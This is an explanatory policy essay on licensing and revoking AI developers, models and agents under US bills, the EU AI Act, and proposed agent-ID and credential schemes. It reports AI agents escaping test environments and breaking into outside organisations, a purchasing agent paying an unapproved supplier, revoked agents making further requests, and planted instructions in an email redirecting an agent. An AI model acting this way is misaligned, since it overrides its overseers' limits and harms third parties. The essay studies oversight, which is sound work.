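Lawmakers have found it hard to cover cheap models without covering harmless ones. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, often at much lower cost. The Center for Data Innovation notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold based on how well a model finds weaknesses in software. A similar test for chemical weapons could catch the start-up's assistant, but only if somebody ran it, and the start-up might avoid doing so for the reason Ball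 and Ramakrishnan describe.

### A developer that splits itself up

Suppose a large developer spends $1.8 billion a year through three subsidiaries, none of which spends as much as $1 billion on its own. One spends $700 million preparing data, another $600 million training models, and the third $500 million developing the systems that run them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such arrangements. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company does. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat several businesses as one employer. Banking law uses a test of common control. Under the US Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, but the Federal Reserve can also decide that a company with a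 smaller stake has control if it has a controlling influence over the bank's management.

They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. This is persuasive for wholly owned subsidiaries, but less so for a start-up that trains models under contract to a large developer and depends on it for chips. The argument is weaker there because the two companies may have different owners and each have good commercial reasons for the deal.

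SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but has no such rule for computing power. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither subsidiary meets that definition if it is read literally. A court might well treat them as one developer, but the legislature could settle the matter by counting affiliates' computing power together.

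The rules for counting cost and compute matter even within one company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that narrow rules let developers leave out large parts of their work, and it supports counting data preparation and the larger "teacher" models used in distillation.

A licence should also name the parent company. If a regulator suspended only the subsidiary that trained the models, the parent could move the weights and staff to another subsidiary.

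### A deployer that modifies an open-weight model

Suppose the freight broker downloads a frontier model's weights and spends $40,000 on fine-tuning. The new version books lorries more reliably, but it also no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks. The broker is far below the spending threshold, and it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 because it used very little computing power itself. Both schemes may cover the original developer, but it didn't make the change and may never learn of it.

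Ball and Ramakrishnan don't address this case directly. Their approach could still influence whether the developer publishes the weights, since a regulator could require the developer to justify publication when others can easily train away the model's refusals. After publication, the regulator would need some authority over the broker, through a rule on deployments or particular uses.

### What a sanction on a company can stop

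*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers rules that would require approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. An order against a company could stop all of these activities, as well as the company's internal use of the model. Training is a practical place to intervene because the largest runs take months and use a large share of a company's chips. If another firm hosts the model on the developer's behalf, the order would have to cover that firm too.

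Such an order leaves downloaded copies running. Researchers who leave the company also still know its training method, and they might use it at a new company that has no licence to revoke.

Suspending a developer's licence does little to fix poor security, since the developer keeps the weights and has less income to pay for guarding them. The regulator would need to order the developer to protect the weights better, move them somewhere safer, or delete them.

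Suspending a whole developer can also be far out of proportion to the fault. Suppose a developer hosts four models for 40,000 businesses, and a new voice model used by 500 of them starts leaking customers' conversations. Suspending the company would also cut off the other 39,500. A regulator would hesitate to do this, as California did with Cruise. The developer would know that, so the threat of suspension may deter it less than a milder penalty the regulator is willing to use.

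Banking regulators have penalties between a fine and closure. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management. The bank kept serving its customers, and the limit lasted until 2025. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from starting large training runs or releasing new models while its existing services continued. This penalty would suit a company with weak internal controls. The regulator would also need the power to suspend a single product, because a limit on new training and releases wouldn't stop the voice model from leaking conversations.

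Stopping the whole company makes more sense when the fault affects everything it does, for example if managers have falsified the safety tests for all its models. Even then, customers may need time to switch providers. When an American bank fails, the authorities usually arrange for another bank to take over its accounts, often over a weekend. A regulator that might have to close an AI developer would need a similar plan, with another company ready to host the models that were still safe to run.

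## The European Union's split between model, system and deployer

The European Union (EU) AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for the companies that develop models, the companies that build products on them and the organisations that use those products. It is mainly a product safety law, not a general licensing scheme.

EU law lets a manufacturer sell most toys and machines without asking a public authority first. The manufacturer checks the product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE mark, and the authorities can inspect it later. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit. Some high-risk systems, including the AI in many medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a member state to assess products. The body can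 suspend or withdraw its certificate, so this part of the Act works much like licensing, but a general-purpose model can be released without a certificate.

### One model, one hiring tool, one employer

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Europe. A software company uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain then uses the tool to fill 2,000 jobs. In the Act's terms, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software company is the provider of an AI system, and the supermarket chain is a deployer.

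The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must document such a model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risks", which include threats to safety, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

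The software company must manage the risks of its hiring tool, check its data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The company carries out its own assessment of the tool, without a notified body, and enters the tool in an EU database. The supermarket must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool.

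The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the developer's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties on the other two companies were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and cover employment tools. The new deadline is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes the same division of duties between model makers and the companies that build on them.

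| Company | What it answers for | Main duties | Apply from | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Documentation, testing and reducing systemic risks | 2 August 2025 | The Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
| Software company | The hiring tool | Self-assessment, CE mark and registration | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| Supermarket | Its use of the tool | Human oversight, logs and notice to applicants | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |

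Some duties covering the tool already apply. For example, if it interviews applicants by chat, the software company has had to make sure since August 2026 that applicants know they are dealing with AI.

A hiring tool that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives the software company a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the tool fairer to applicants.

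An organisation's role can also change. Suppose the supermarket instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants instead of buying the hiring tool. It has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that the software company would have had. This applies even if the supermarket only writes a few lines of instructions and does no training.

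### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Like the FAA's rules for aircraft, this test depends partly on the effect of the change. The provider can plan changes in advance, much as a medical device maker can, but does not need a regulator to approve the plan.

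Under the separate test for models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines use the modification's computing power to estimate this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

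The model in the example took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is 10^25. If the software company fine-tunes it on old job applications with 6 × 10^21 operations, it uses 0.02% of the original compute. It would have to use about 1,700 times as much to become a provider of the model. It is still the provider of the hiring tool, however much compute it uses.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the software company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the example, the substitute threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the real threshold. A company could therefore become a provider under the substitute threshold even if it would not under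 the real one.

Even a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data.

The high threshold spares thousands of businesses from paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger. The freight broker that spent $40,000 on fine-tuning and removed its model's refusals to help with cyberattacks would fall far below the one-third threshold. The general test might still cover the broker, since removing those refusals could well increase systemic risk, but by the Commission's threshold it would seem not to be a provider.

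The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, which starts with the first large training run. The developer's duties continue throughout that life, so nobody has to decide which updates need fresh approval, and no particular update has to wait for an outside examination.

### The missing definition of a model

The one-third rule applies only to changes in the model, so companies need to know which parts of a product belong to it. The Act never defines "AI model", and Sun and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to determine which company has which duties. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give some guidance by describing models as components that become systems once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface.

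Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, so the hiring tool's fine-tuned weights would belong to the model. The instruction to prefer applicants with retail experience, the database of applications and the screen that shows the ranking would belong to the rest of the system. The software company could rewrite that instruction and reorder every applicant without using any training compute, so the one-third rule would not apply. Any regulation of the change would have to come from the rules on high-risk systems.

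A dispute over Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows why a company might prefer one definition of a model to another. Clearview trained its system on up to three billion images, and regulators argued that the system violated people's privacy. The company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so a better definition of a model would probably not have settled the case.

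### Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

The Commission had to wait a year to enforce the developers' duties. It gained the powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, independent experts could carry out these evaluations for the Office.

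The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what it can then ask of the developer:

- to comply with its duties;
- to reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. The Commission's request is formally only a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

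The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for the deployers that already have it. This distinction suits a boxed product better than a hosted model. A developer supplies a hosted model each time the model answers a request, so the Commission would need to specify whether a withdrawal cuts off existing customers or only prevents new ones from signing up. Recalling downloaded weights would be difficult because the developer doesn't control the copies.

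Withdrawing the model would not automatically withdraw the hiring tool, which is a separate product with its own declaration and CE mark. If the tool relied on the hosted model, it would stop working as soon as the developer shut that model down. If the software company had downloaded the weights, the tool could keep ranking applicants until a national authority acted against it.

National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, a provider can also lose the right to sell its system if it fails to correct a faulty CE mark or a missing registration. If an authority withdraws a risky system and neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the authorities in other member states must restrict it too.

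The software company could replace the withdrawn model, but this would probably be a substantial modification, and the company would have to assess the tool again. It could prepare by including a second model in its original assessment, so that the switch would count as a planned change. Meanwhile the supermarket would have to read the applications itself. At three minutes each, 60,000 applications would take 3,000 hours, or about a month's work for 20 people.

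The Act also provides a way to trace a fault from the tool to the model. Suppose a national authority finds that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, but can't tell whether the bias comes from the weights or the software company's fine-tuning. If the authority can't get the information it needs from the developer, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The software company can also complain to the Office if it believes the developer has broken the rules. This partly answers Lorica's worry that regulators of AI use could not separate a model's faults from a deployer's mistakes.

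If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the Office's enforcement role.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries concern AI agents that escaped from their developers' test environments in 2026. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

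Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

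Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. In early December the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies, but formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

The Act is hard to apply because the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies at that stage.

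The Act has two relevant exemptions. One covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. Together, these provisions seem to protect a developer testing a new model in its own laboratory.

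The Commission could point out that the second exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", and that an agent that breaks into another company's computers certainly affects the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer whose agent escaped by accident could answer that it never intended such a trial.

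There is a stronger argument if the tested model was already on sale. Its developer would already have had a duty to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and it would be odd if that duty lapsed whenever the developer ran another test. The developer has a better case if the model was unreleased.

Developers also use models they have not released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and treats it as an open question whether the Act covers such use. For AI systems, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, which supports applying the Act. The rules for models depend more on whether the model has been placed on the market. A recital suggests that a model used internally can count as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service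 for others or affects people's rights. This might cover a developer that uses a model to write the code for a commercial product, but probably not one that uses it only to study training methods.

If a developer tests a model in California and has not released it in the EU, the Commission would need another basis for jurisdiction, such as the use of the system's output in the EU.

Narrowing the exemptions could burden researchers with no ties to commercial AI. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already often fails to account for how AI researchers work. For example, a university group that publishes a general-purpose model may struggle to show that research is the model's sole purpose when anyone can download it for any use.

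Legislators could instead require developers to assess containment before tests that give highly capable agents hacking tools or a connection that might lead to the internet, whether or not they plan to sell the model. This rule would not affect a student testing a small classifier. The present exemptions depend largely on whether a model has reached the market, but a developer may run thousands of copies before then, and a single copy can break into another organisation.

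### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Game theory gives some support to the EU's decision to regulate both developers and the companies that build on their models. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied how a rule for either the developer or the company building on its model changes what the other does.

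Their game has two firms, a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one firm, both or neither. The firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the downstream firm decides how much to add. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

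The simplest version leaves out performance. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: half the final safety, minus (developer's contribution)²;
- downstream firm: half the final safety, minus (downstream firm's contribution)².

Without regulation, each firm contributes until a little more safety would cost as much as the extra revenue it brings in. That happens at 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

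Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the firms would have reached without the rule. The developer can then stop investing in safety and still earn 0.245, its half of the revenue. The downstream firm must supply all 0.49 itself, at a cost of about 0.240, but its half of the revenue leaves it a tiny profit, so it stays in business and safety falls to 0.49.

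The developer could not have done this without the rule. If it had contributed nothing, the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned just 0.125. The minimum standard guarantees that someone else makes up the difference.

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, most of all just above 0.375, where it falls by almost a quarter. The table shows the results of the paper's equations for stricter rules, with revenue still split equally.

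| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream minimum of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer minimum of 0.5, downstream minimum of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the downstream firm alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves that firm with no profit, so any extra cost would drive it out of the market. Regulating both firms achieves the same safety and makes both better off than they would be without rules.

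The firms could not rely on a promise to invest 0.5 each. Once the developer had invested its 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the agreed 0.5. The final level would then be 0.75, and the developer would earn only 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. Rules for both firms prevent this, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a "commitment device".

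They prove that some weak downstream rule will backfire in every one-attribute game of this form, as long as neither firm takes all the revenue. In their own worked example, the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator sets the minimum at 0.49. Safety again falls to 0.49, and the developer takes about 88% of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they compared.

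The result depends on the assumptions that the firms know each other's costs and the regulator's standard, that they comply fully, and that customers pay more for a safer product. It also depends on treating safety as a single quantity that either firm can increase. This is plausible for some faults in a hiring tool, since the software company can test for bias and correct part of it. It is much less plausible for a model that can help make a biological weapon, because the software company can't make up for the developer's failure to remove that ability.

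A developer with many kinds of customers may also react less than the one in the two-firm game. If most of its revenue came from programmers who wanted a safe model, it would be unlikely to cut its safety work because of a rule on hiring tools. With several downstream markets, the effect can vary, and in one of the paper's examples a rule on all three downstream firms reduced safety in two markets.

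The game doesn't estimate the effect of any actual law, as Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East. Still, it suggests that the EU's delay to the high-risk rules is less harmful than a delay to the developer's duties would have been. Until December 2027, the developer has safety duties and the software company mostly does not. In the paper's three-market example, regulating only the developer improved safety slightly in every market.

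Bias in hiring is a greater concern. The developer must address systemic risks, but the Act sets no standard for how fairly its model ranks job applicants. When the high-risk rules begin, the software company will bear most of the responsibility for fairness, which is close to the arrangement that can backfire. The hiring tool should still become fairer if the software company's standard is stricter than what the two companies would have achieved anyway. But if the standard is weaker, the developer may leave the work to the software company, and the supermarket's applicants could be worse off than before.

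## Identifying and revoking individual AI agents

The EU's rules apply to models and to the products built on them, so withdrawing either one stops every copy, including those that work properly. To stop a single agent, a regulator or company must be able to tell it apart from the other copies. Researchers have proposed agent IDs for this purpose. It would be hard to license or suspend individual agents without something like an agent ID, although an ID is not itself a licence, because nobody has to examine the agent before issuing one.

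### What an agent ID contains

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The ID contains a unique identifier and attributes such as the company running the instance, the results of safety tests, past incidents and any other instances it has started. Some attributes describe only that instance, while others, such as test results, may apply to every copy of the system.

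An instance in this sense is roughly one chat session with one user, and even regenerating an answer creates a new instance, so it is usually too small a unit to license.

People also need to trust the ID. An attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in a real company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, protects against forgery. Preventing someone from reusing a genuine ID also requires a secure link between the ID and what its agent sends.

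*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at two things an ID could carry. One is a link to the person or company that is accountable for the agent, much as a number plate leads to a car's registered keeper. An intermediary could keep that name private and release it only when the law required. The other is a certificate in which somebody vouches for a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without supervision.

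Certification comes closest to licensing, because a certifier can check an agent before issuing a certificate and revoke the certificate later. But a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. TRUSTe, the paper's example, certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. The paper also leaves open when a certifier should revoke a certificate, since a claim about how an agent will behave may become less reliable the longer the agent runs.

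An agent also needs proof that someone has authorised it to act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, explains that agents often act under their user's own login, so the service's records can't show whether the user or the agent did something. The paper recommends giving the agent a token (a digital pass that software presents to a service) that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it.

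These ideas have since entered mainstream guidance. A scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is "traceable identity". This principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, and for credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't pass on.

### A purchasing agent and its ten subagents

Suppose a hotel chain deploys four purchasing agents, one for each region, and registers the deployment with its bank and main suppliers. All four run on a model that an outside developer hosts. A manager authorises the northern agent to spend up to £20,000 this week with approved suppliers. The agent starts ten subagents, one to buy towels, another to buy cleaning products, and so on. The other three regional agents also start ten subagents each, so the chain has 44 agents running.

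*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of chain of authority, which runs from the user, through the organisation that configures the agents, to the main agent, its subagents and the services they use. Authority should shrink, or at least never grow, at each step. The towel subagent might therefore receive a token that lets it spend £2,000 with approved suppliers.

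The bank would need to keep a running total of spending for the whole group of subagents, as well as limiting each one. If the northern agent passed its £20,000 limit on to each of its ten subagents, none would have more authority than the agent that started it, but together they could spend £200,000. Surapani and colleagues count limits on the combined effect of separate actions among the main unsolved problems.

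Now the towel subagent pays £1,800 to a supplier that isn't on the approved list. The bank accepts the payment because the token is genuine and the amount is under £2,000. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a valid token doesn't prove that the agent has authority for the specific action it requests.

A better check would compare the payment with the manager's instructions. South describes a Google protocol that creates one signed record of what the user asked for and another of the specific purchase. If the manager's record had included the supplier list, the bank could have spotted the mismatch. The manager could instead approve every purchase, but people who receive hundreds of requests tend to approve them without reading them. South suggests letting routine actions through and asking a person about unusual ones, such as a first payment to a new supplier.

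Once the chain discovers the payment, it could seek to revoke permission at any of four levels.

| What is revoked | What should stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent's credential | The towel subagent | The other 43 purchasing agents |
| The northern agent's authority | That agent and its ten subagents | The 33 agents in other regions |
| The deployment's registration | All 44 purchasing agents | The chain's other AI systems |
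| Access to the model | Everything the chain runs on that model, including a chatbot for guests | Systems that run on other models |

The right level for revocation depends on the cause of the error. If a false invoice misled the towel subagent, revoking its credential may be enough. If the northern agent gave its subagents an old supplier list, all ten probably have it, and the chain should suspend the northern agent. If the deployment's instructions don't mention approved suppliers, all four regions are at risk. If the model ignores the rule however clearly the instructions state it, the problem also affects the developer's other customers.

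None of these steps recovers the £1,800, which the bank would have to reverse separately. Cutting off the model leaves the agents' credentials valid. If the chain's software automatically switched to another developer's model, the agents could go on spending, so the chain should cancel the credentials too. If the chain had downloaded the model's weights, the developer could not cut off the model.

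The chain can revoke one subagent only if that subagent has its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords software uses to access a service. If all 44 purchasing agents share one key, the chain can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest.

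### From registration to retirement

A register of agents could put each one in one of four states:

- **Registered:** the register lists the agent's owner, model and configuration, but the agent has no working credential yet.
- **Active:** the agent can obtain credentials and use them within its limits.
- **Suspended:** services refuse the agent's requests, while its owner preserves its memory and logs for investigators. The agent can become active again.
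- **Retired:** the agent has permanently lost its permissions, and nobody can reuse its identifier.

The difference between suspending and retiring an agent matters for security. South warns that an agent that has lost only its current credentials may still have a registration and trusted connections to other services, which an attacker might later exploit. When an organisation retires an agent, it should therefore remove the agent's permissions from every connected service and hand over any unfinished work. The register should keep the entry, marked as retired, because investigators may need to know a year later who was responsible for the towel payment.

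A subagent that lasts two minutes would not need four states, since it may finish before anyone could suspend it. Listing the subagents in the northern agent's record would be enough to trace what each one did.

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when a revocation arrives late. If a faulty agent can make a payment every ten seconds, a credential that lasts a day allows 8,640 payments, and one that lasts five minutes allows 30. South also suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. A credential that allows three payments of up to £2,000 each puts at most £6,000 at risk, however long the revocation takes.

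The drawback is that agents must keep renewing their credentials. With a five-minute limit, the hotel chain's 44 agents would need 12,672 renewals a day. If the service that issues credentials broke down for longer than five minutes, all purchasing would stop.

### Why a revocation order may not stop the agent

Revoking the northern agent's authority should also stop its ten subagents, but whether it does depends on how they got their tokens. In one arrangement, the agent requests a narrower token from a central server each time it starts a subagent. This is slower, but the server has a record of every subagent. In another, the agent creates the narrower tokens itself without contacting the server, so the server may have no record of the subagents. South calls revocation in such systems a largely unsolved problem.

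Services can subscribe to immediate notices of revocation instead of waiting for a token to expire. But even a notice that arrives safely may not stop the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
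5. Every gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use, starts refusing the agent's requests.
6. The agent causes no further effects during a stated period.

The researchers tested whether a revocation order could be stored without being enforced. Their system had two receivers, each of which passed orders to four gateways. When they cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, the receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways never received it. Of the 225 requests sent after the revocation, 112 took effect, which was every request that went through those four gateways. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a separate set of machines. When the order reached all eight gateways, no requests took effect.

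The researchers chose which gateways to cut off, so the 112 failures cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. They show that an acknowledgement looks the same whether or not the agent has stopped.

In another test, Liu and colleagues used a live agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the last one. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 requests the agent made afterwards. When the revocation order was stored but not enforced, the agent made 344 more requests, which caused 145 changes to files and databases.

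A regulator that suspends the northern agent should therefore ask each gateway for confirmation, then check the bank's records for later payments. This proves only that the agent stopped at the gateways and during the period the regulator checked. A gateway that has lost its connection can't receive new revocations. It could block every agent until the connection returns, which would be sensible for payments but needlessly disruptive for stock lookups.

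### Services that don't ask for an ID

Revoking a credential stops an agent only from dealing with parties that check credentials. If the hotel chain's bank requires a valid credential but a towel supplier lets anyone order on account, the bank can block the subagent's payments while the supplier keeps accepting its orders. Chan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. They add that a service used by both agents and ordinary software may struggle to demand IDs, because ordinary software has none.

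The 2024 paper recommended only limited experiments. Chan and colleagues thought a service could restrict how often an agent without an ID made requests, but should still let it in. This was reasonable for a trial, but under a licensing scheme an agent whose ID had been cancelled could carry on more slowly. For a suspension to work, at least the services that handle dangerous or expensive actions would have to refuse unlicensed agents.

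Identifying AI agents might become normal practice without a law. The 2024 paper notes that secure web connections became normal without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted them. Banks and card companies could promote identification for purchasing agents in the same way. They already have to check who their customers are, and sellers have to follow their rules to be paid.

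How far a company can enforce a revocation also depends on where its agents work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company can control every agent in its own systems. In a marketplace that several companies share, control depends on the rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents. The hotel chain could stop the towel subagent in its own purchasing software within seconds. A suppliers' marketplace could make valid credentials a condition of membership, but a supplier on the open internet might never hear of the suspension.

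### Fresh copies and changed configurations

After the chain revokes the towel subagent, the northern agent still has towels to buy. It may start an eleventh subagent with the same instructions, which would have a new identifier and a clean record. Such software normally replaces a worker that has stopped, so this can happen within seconds and without anyone intending it. Revocation is therefore easier to get around for an agent than for a doctor, who can't come back as a different person after losing a licence.

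Whoever issues credentials should therefore check the owner and the configuration as well as the identifier. If the chain has an unresolved suspension for towel purchasing, the issuer could refuse new credentials for that work until the chain shows it has fixed the cause. So a single agent is a good unit for an emergency stop, but a lasting penalty has to apply to the deployment or the company.

The opposite problem arises when an agent changes but keeps its identifier. If the chain replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the tests behind the original approval may no longer apply. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to build a hash of the model and its software version into the agent's identity, so that any change to the model makes the identity invalid. A register could do the same with the standing instructions.

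This would catch a change of model, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would also cancel all 44 credentials. The register would need something like the FAA's distinction between minor and major changes.

Identity checks would not catch planted instructions, such as text in a supplier's email that redirects the agent to someone else's purposes. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout. Limits on how much the agent can spend, and with whom, still protect the chain.

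### Privacy and cost

The records that make an agent traceable can also expose the people it works for. If a clinic, a pharmacy and a lawyer all see the same identifier on someone's personal agent, they could combine their records and learn more than that person told any one of them. Chan and colleagues worry in the 2025 paper that reduced anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and that leaked records would help attackers find valuable targets.

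One remedy would be to give the agent a different identifier for each service, with an intermediary that could link the identifiers if a court ordered it. South also describes cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact, such as its authority to see medical data, without revealing its identity. These methods are hard to combine with existing standards, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that the timing and number of checks could still reveal a good deal about an organisation's agents.

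Strict requirements also favour large companies, which can pay staff to manage credentials. Services may refuse an agent from a small firm or volunteer project even if it is safe. Otsuka and colleagues warn that employees whose agents are blocked may move their work to unmonitored tools, so a rule intended to improve oversight could reduce it.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify where an agent can do serious harm. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most warranted for agents that make financial transactions or contact people. In the hotel example, the bank already knows whose account it is, so a credential that also identifies the agent takes away little privacy and makes it much easier to stop the right agent. An agent that only reads train timetables could reasonably remain anonymous.

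### Registration rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require individual AI agents to be registered. The closest measures either apply to services or products or are only guidance.

China comes closest to having a system for identifying individual AI agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, providers of generative AI services to the public must file them with the Cyberspace Administration, which creates an official record of each service but not of every agent running on it. The administration's 2026 implementation guide on agents calls for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is working on identity codes for agents and rules for issuing their credentials.

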